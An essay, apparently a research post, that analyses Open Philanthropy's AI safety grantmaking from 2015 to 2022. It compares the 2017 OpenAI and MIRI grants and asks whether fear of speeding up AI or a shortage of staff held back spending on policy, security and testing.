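| Grant that might fail | 40% chance of 100 units of good, 60% chance of nothing | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that might do harm | 40% chance of 100 units of good, 20% chance of 100 units of harm, 40% chance of nothing | 20 units | $50,000 |

A funder that wants a unit of benefit for every $40,000 will make the first grant and refuse the second, even though the second also does good on average. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to reject a grant because it might do harm. But it funded other governance work instead, such as research on which goals would help, scholarships, and advice for officials, so its caution probably changed what it funded more than how much it spent.

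Caution probably slowed spending in the first years. In 2016 Karnofsky warned that grants for thinking about the misuse of AI could "backfire", because the people who received them would want publicity for their subject and might provoke bad regulation. He wanted to consult widely before making major grants. His team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it didn't know well, and had talked with 25 of them when he wrote. Premise 5 is partly true of this period, but Karnofsky feared hostile researchers and bad regulation rather than faster AI.

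### Two grants from 2017

If fear of acceleration had guided Open Philanthropy, it should have been most careful about funding frontier labs. Its 2017 grants to OpenAI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) allow a comparison.

| | OpenAI, March 2017 | MIRI, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $30 million over three years | $3.75 million over three years |
| Yearly average | $10 million | $1.25 million |
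| Share of recipient's spending | About 35% of 2017 expenses | About half the yearly budget |
| Main work | Advancing AI research | Theoretical research on AI safety |
| Main doubt Open Philanthropy expressed | Whether OpenAI would keep sharing its views on risk | Whether MIRI's approach to safety was valuable |

OpenAI received eight times as much. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that OpenAI's grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

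The difference in grant size is a weaker criticism than it looks, because OpenAI was a much larger organisation and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more relative to each group's spending. MIRI could not have used $10 million a year well in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) also said that it often hesitated to supply too much of a group's funding, and that it was comfortable with its share at OpenAI because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

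Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI in 2016 and gave it only $500,000. It wasn't convinced by MIRI's research, found its quality hard to judge, and worried that a larger grant would look like too strong an endorsement. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it changed its mind largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of its technical advisers' arguments still left it sceptical.

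Open Philanthropy worried about endorsing MIRI too strongly, but the following year it gave OpenAI 60 times as much and took a seat on its board. Hoffman thought OpenAI's real benefit from the deal was the endorsement. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that implicit endorsement was the OpenAI grant's main possible harm, Open Philanthropy was careful about endorsing MIRI, when that could do little to speed up AI, but ignored the same risk with OpenAI, where an endorsement could do much more.

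MIRI had played some part in speeding up AI, since its conference had helped DeepMind's founders meet their biggest early investor. But the 2017 grant mostly paid for salaries, and theoretical work on probability is a long way from training larger models. A funder concerned mainly with which grant was more likely to speed up AI would have demanded more evidence from OpenAI than from MIRI. Open Philanthropy checked the quality of MIRI's work more strictly, which suggests that it was mostly trying to avoid wasting money.

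The 2020 account shows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy was more often unsure whether work would help or harm in governance than in technical safety research, although technical safety research had produced the method that later helped make ChatGPT popular. That ranking may have been reasonable, because a bad law can do great harm without speeding up AI. But it means Open Philanthropy was often most cautious where the risk of speeding up AI was fairly small.

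### Whether funders learned from the OpenAI grant

A defender can accept all this and say that the OpenAI grant made funders careful. Before 2017 nobody had seen a safety donor fund a frontier lab on that scale. By 2020 Open Philanthropy was publicly asking whether faster AI would leave too little time to prepare, a question missing from its 2017 announcement. That year it listed 37 grants it had made at least partly for AI governance. The OpenAI grant, by then three years old, was the only one to a frontier lab.

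Funders probably did learn something. But OpenAI no longer needed donations after 2019, so Open Philanthropy had little reason to give it another grant, even if happy with the first. Moskovitz also bought shares in Anthropic in 2021, so he clearly hadn't concluded that safety-minded funders should avoid putting money into labs.

Fear of backfire based on the OpenAI grant also can't explain low spending before 2017, when the grant was made. If the lesson of the grant was that funding labs is risky, that was a reason to stop funding labs and spend the money elsewhere.

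Defenders can answer that money spent elsewhere also helped the labs, since some trainees took capabilities jobs and some safety research improved products. A funder that noticed this might have distrusted all its grants. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who worried about sending people to Anthropic thought this fear was exaggerated. In their view, nearly all the capability advances by people from the safety community, including GPT-3, came from people who were trying to improve capabilities. They saw one exception, which was applied work on learning from human feedback.

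They also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that is only incidentally related. If that is roughly right, a dollar spent on ordinary safety research speeds up AI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on a capabilities team, before accounting for money that others would have supplied anyway.

### Safer uses for the money before 2023

Critics say that policy work, computer security and independent testing of AI models could have taken much more money with little risk of speeding up AI. Whether they are right depends on how much more money those fields could have used at the time.

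In 2017, other safety groups could not have used much more money. By AI Impacts' estimate, the whole AI safety field spent $6.56 million in 2016. If Open Philanthropy had offered these groups the $10 million a year it gave OpenAI, they would have had to more than double their spending at once to use it all, and new groups take time to find leaders and staff. Some of the money would probably have gone unspent for a few years. Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes its early work as building institutions and helping people prepare for careers in the field, which was a sensible but slow response to this problem.

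Independent testing was the least available of the three alternatives. Models before GPT-3 could do little that was dangerous, and outside groups began testing leading models for dangerous abilities only around 2022. A funder could have paid for better testing methods a year or two before that, but could hardly have done so in 2017. Even after testing began, according to one commenter, the testing groups ARC and METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

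The critics have a better case on security. Software companies and banks already employed large numbers of security engineers, so a donor could have paid experienced people to work out how to prevent the theft of AI models. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy recognised early that this work was important but was probably too slow to hire for it, and that for years nobody there was clearly responsible for it. This again suggests that a shortage of staff, rather than fear of doing harm, slowed the spending.

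Opportunities to fund AI security were also limited. In 2017, AI labs published much of their work and had few models worth stealing. Once they had valuable models, they also had commercial reasons to protect them, so a donor might have paid for security that a lab would have bought anyway. The best opportunity was probably between 2020 and 2022, in research that no single company had much reason to fund, such as standards every lab could use.

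Policy work could have absorbed the most money. Open Philanthropy began its 2020 account with an example from the end of the Cold War. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a group of experts to study what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. In late 1991 Ash Carter, one of the experts, briefed US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who won over other senators within weeks. The programme they created had helped eliminate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013.

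The foundations could act quickly because nuclear policy was an old field with many experts. AI policy had few of them, and Open Philanthropy reported in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. The number of grants it made almost entirely for governance was small until that year:

| Year | Grants more than 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 |
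| 2016 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 |

Open Philanthropy's single grant in 2019 was larger than its grant to OpenAI. It gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University centre that advises the US government. The centre's founder, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the US intelligence services and could quickly recruit experts in technology and national security. Policy work could evidently absorb a lot of money by 2019 if the right person was available to lead it.

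If Open Philanthropy had found founders for two more centres of that size by 2021, policy work would have received another $22 million a year, more than a quarter of what the main funders spent on all AI safety in 2023. The centres might have given some bad advice, and a campaign for strict laws might have provoked opponents earlier. But the centres would have sped up AI far less than giving $22 million a year to a frontier lab. People who could lead such centres were rare, and Open Philanthropy would have needed more staff to look for them.
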